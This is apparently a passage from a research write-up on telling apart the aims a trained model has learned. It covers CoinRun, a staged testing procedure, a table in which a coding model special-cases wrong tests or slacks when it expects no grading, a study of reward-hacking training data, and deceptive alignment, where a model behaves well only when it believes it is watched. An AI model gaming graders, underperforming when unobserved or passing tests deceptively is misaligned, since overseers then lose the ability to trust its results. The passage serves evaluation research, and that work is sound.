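*Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes* (2026) objects to the idea that models always seek reward, because such models would be less trustworthy than the ones people use. A critic in the same discussion replies that evidence of goal-seeking is growing across models. Both observations could be correct, because a model that adapts to its grader only when it expects to be graded would behave normally in everyday use.

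None of these studies has all three features that make CoinRun informative: a reward known to be correct, reward-based training, and a test that distinguishes between the aims the model could have learned. The argument applies to language models in principle, but the direct evidence still comes mostly from small game-playing agents.

### Tests that separate candidate aims

The CoinRun experiments suggest a procedure for other systems:

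1. List the aims that would have earned a high reward in training. The list should include simpler substitutes and the grader's approval.
2. Build situations in which these aims recommend different actions.
3. Check that the model still has the skill it needs there. Otherwise a failure says nothing about its aim.
4. Change the surroundings one feature at a time, such as the layout, the wording or the available tools.
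5. Run the same tests on models from several seeds.

For a model trained to write programs, the comparison might look like this:

| Situation | Aims at a correct program | Aims to pass the visible tests | Aims to please the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visible tests are right | Writes a correct program | Writes a correct program | Writes a correct program |
| One visible test is wrong | Writes a correct program | Treats that case specially | Depends on what it expects the grader to reward |
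| One test is wrong, and the prompt says that the grader penalises special cases | Writes a correct program | Treats that case specially | Writes a correct program |
| The model has good reason to think that nobody will grade the work | Writes a correct program | Passes the tests | May make less effort |

A few well-chosen situations can provide more evidence about what an agent pursues than any number of ordinary ones. Suppose an agent that seeks the coin finds it in 95% of the random levels, and an agent that ignores it touches it in 30%. One success multiplies the odds in favour of coin-seeking by $0.95/0.30 \approx 3.2$, and five successes in five independent levels multiply them by about 320.

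Several seeds are necessary because runs with equal scores can have learned different things. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to this general problem in 2020, calling it *underspecification*. Langosco and colleagues explain that a deep network can learn many patterns that fit the training data equally well, so the designer may have to provide more information to determine which one it learns. If five models have the same training reward but two run past the coin, the training levels didn't determine which aim the models learned, and the other three may have succeeded by luck. If all five pass the test, that is some evidence for the training recipe, though limited by the small number of runs. Agreement between seeds isn't enough, since the CoinRun agents learned the same wrong aim.

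Asking the model what it has learned to pursue is a poor substitute for these tests. Jose and Stastny trained copies of their model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The copies then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, which suggested that they no longer associated it with bad behaviour. But after learning to hack, they became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, while the other models scored from 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs.

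When a test shows that the model has learned the wrong aim, the designer can add similar situations to the training set, as the experiment with randomly placed coins did. Those situations no longer test generalisation, so the next test needs new ones.

### What a passed test leaves open

A test can distinguish only between the aims its designers have listed. Letting the agent pass through the wall could show whether it was moving right or seeking the wall because someone had thought of both aims. A model may also have an aim that matches the intended one in every tested situation but differs in others. If it passes 300 random tests without a failure, it could still fail in up to 1% of situations like those tested, at 95% confidence, and this estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of situations.

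Tests are also less informative if the model can recognise them. Hubinger and colleagues describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a model understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to something else. Such a model would behave well whenever it believed someone was watching. It would be as likely to pass a test as a model with the right aim, so a pass would not change the odds that the model's aim is right. Tests that look like ordinary use are harder to recognise. Reading the model's reasoning can also help, but OpenAI warns that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

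The trained model's aim may also change after the test, through further training or its own thinking. *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model* (2026) lists reflection and deliberation among the important influences on an AI's motivations that the behavioral selection model leaves out. A developer therefore has to keep checking the trained model's decisions during deployment, and can rely on those checks to catch a wrong aim only where the harm from a single bad decision would be tolerable.
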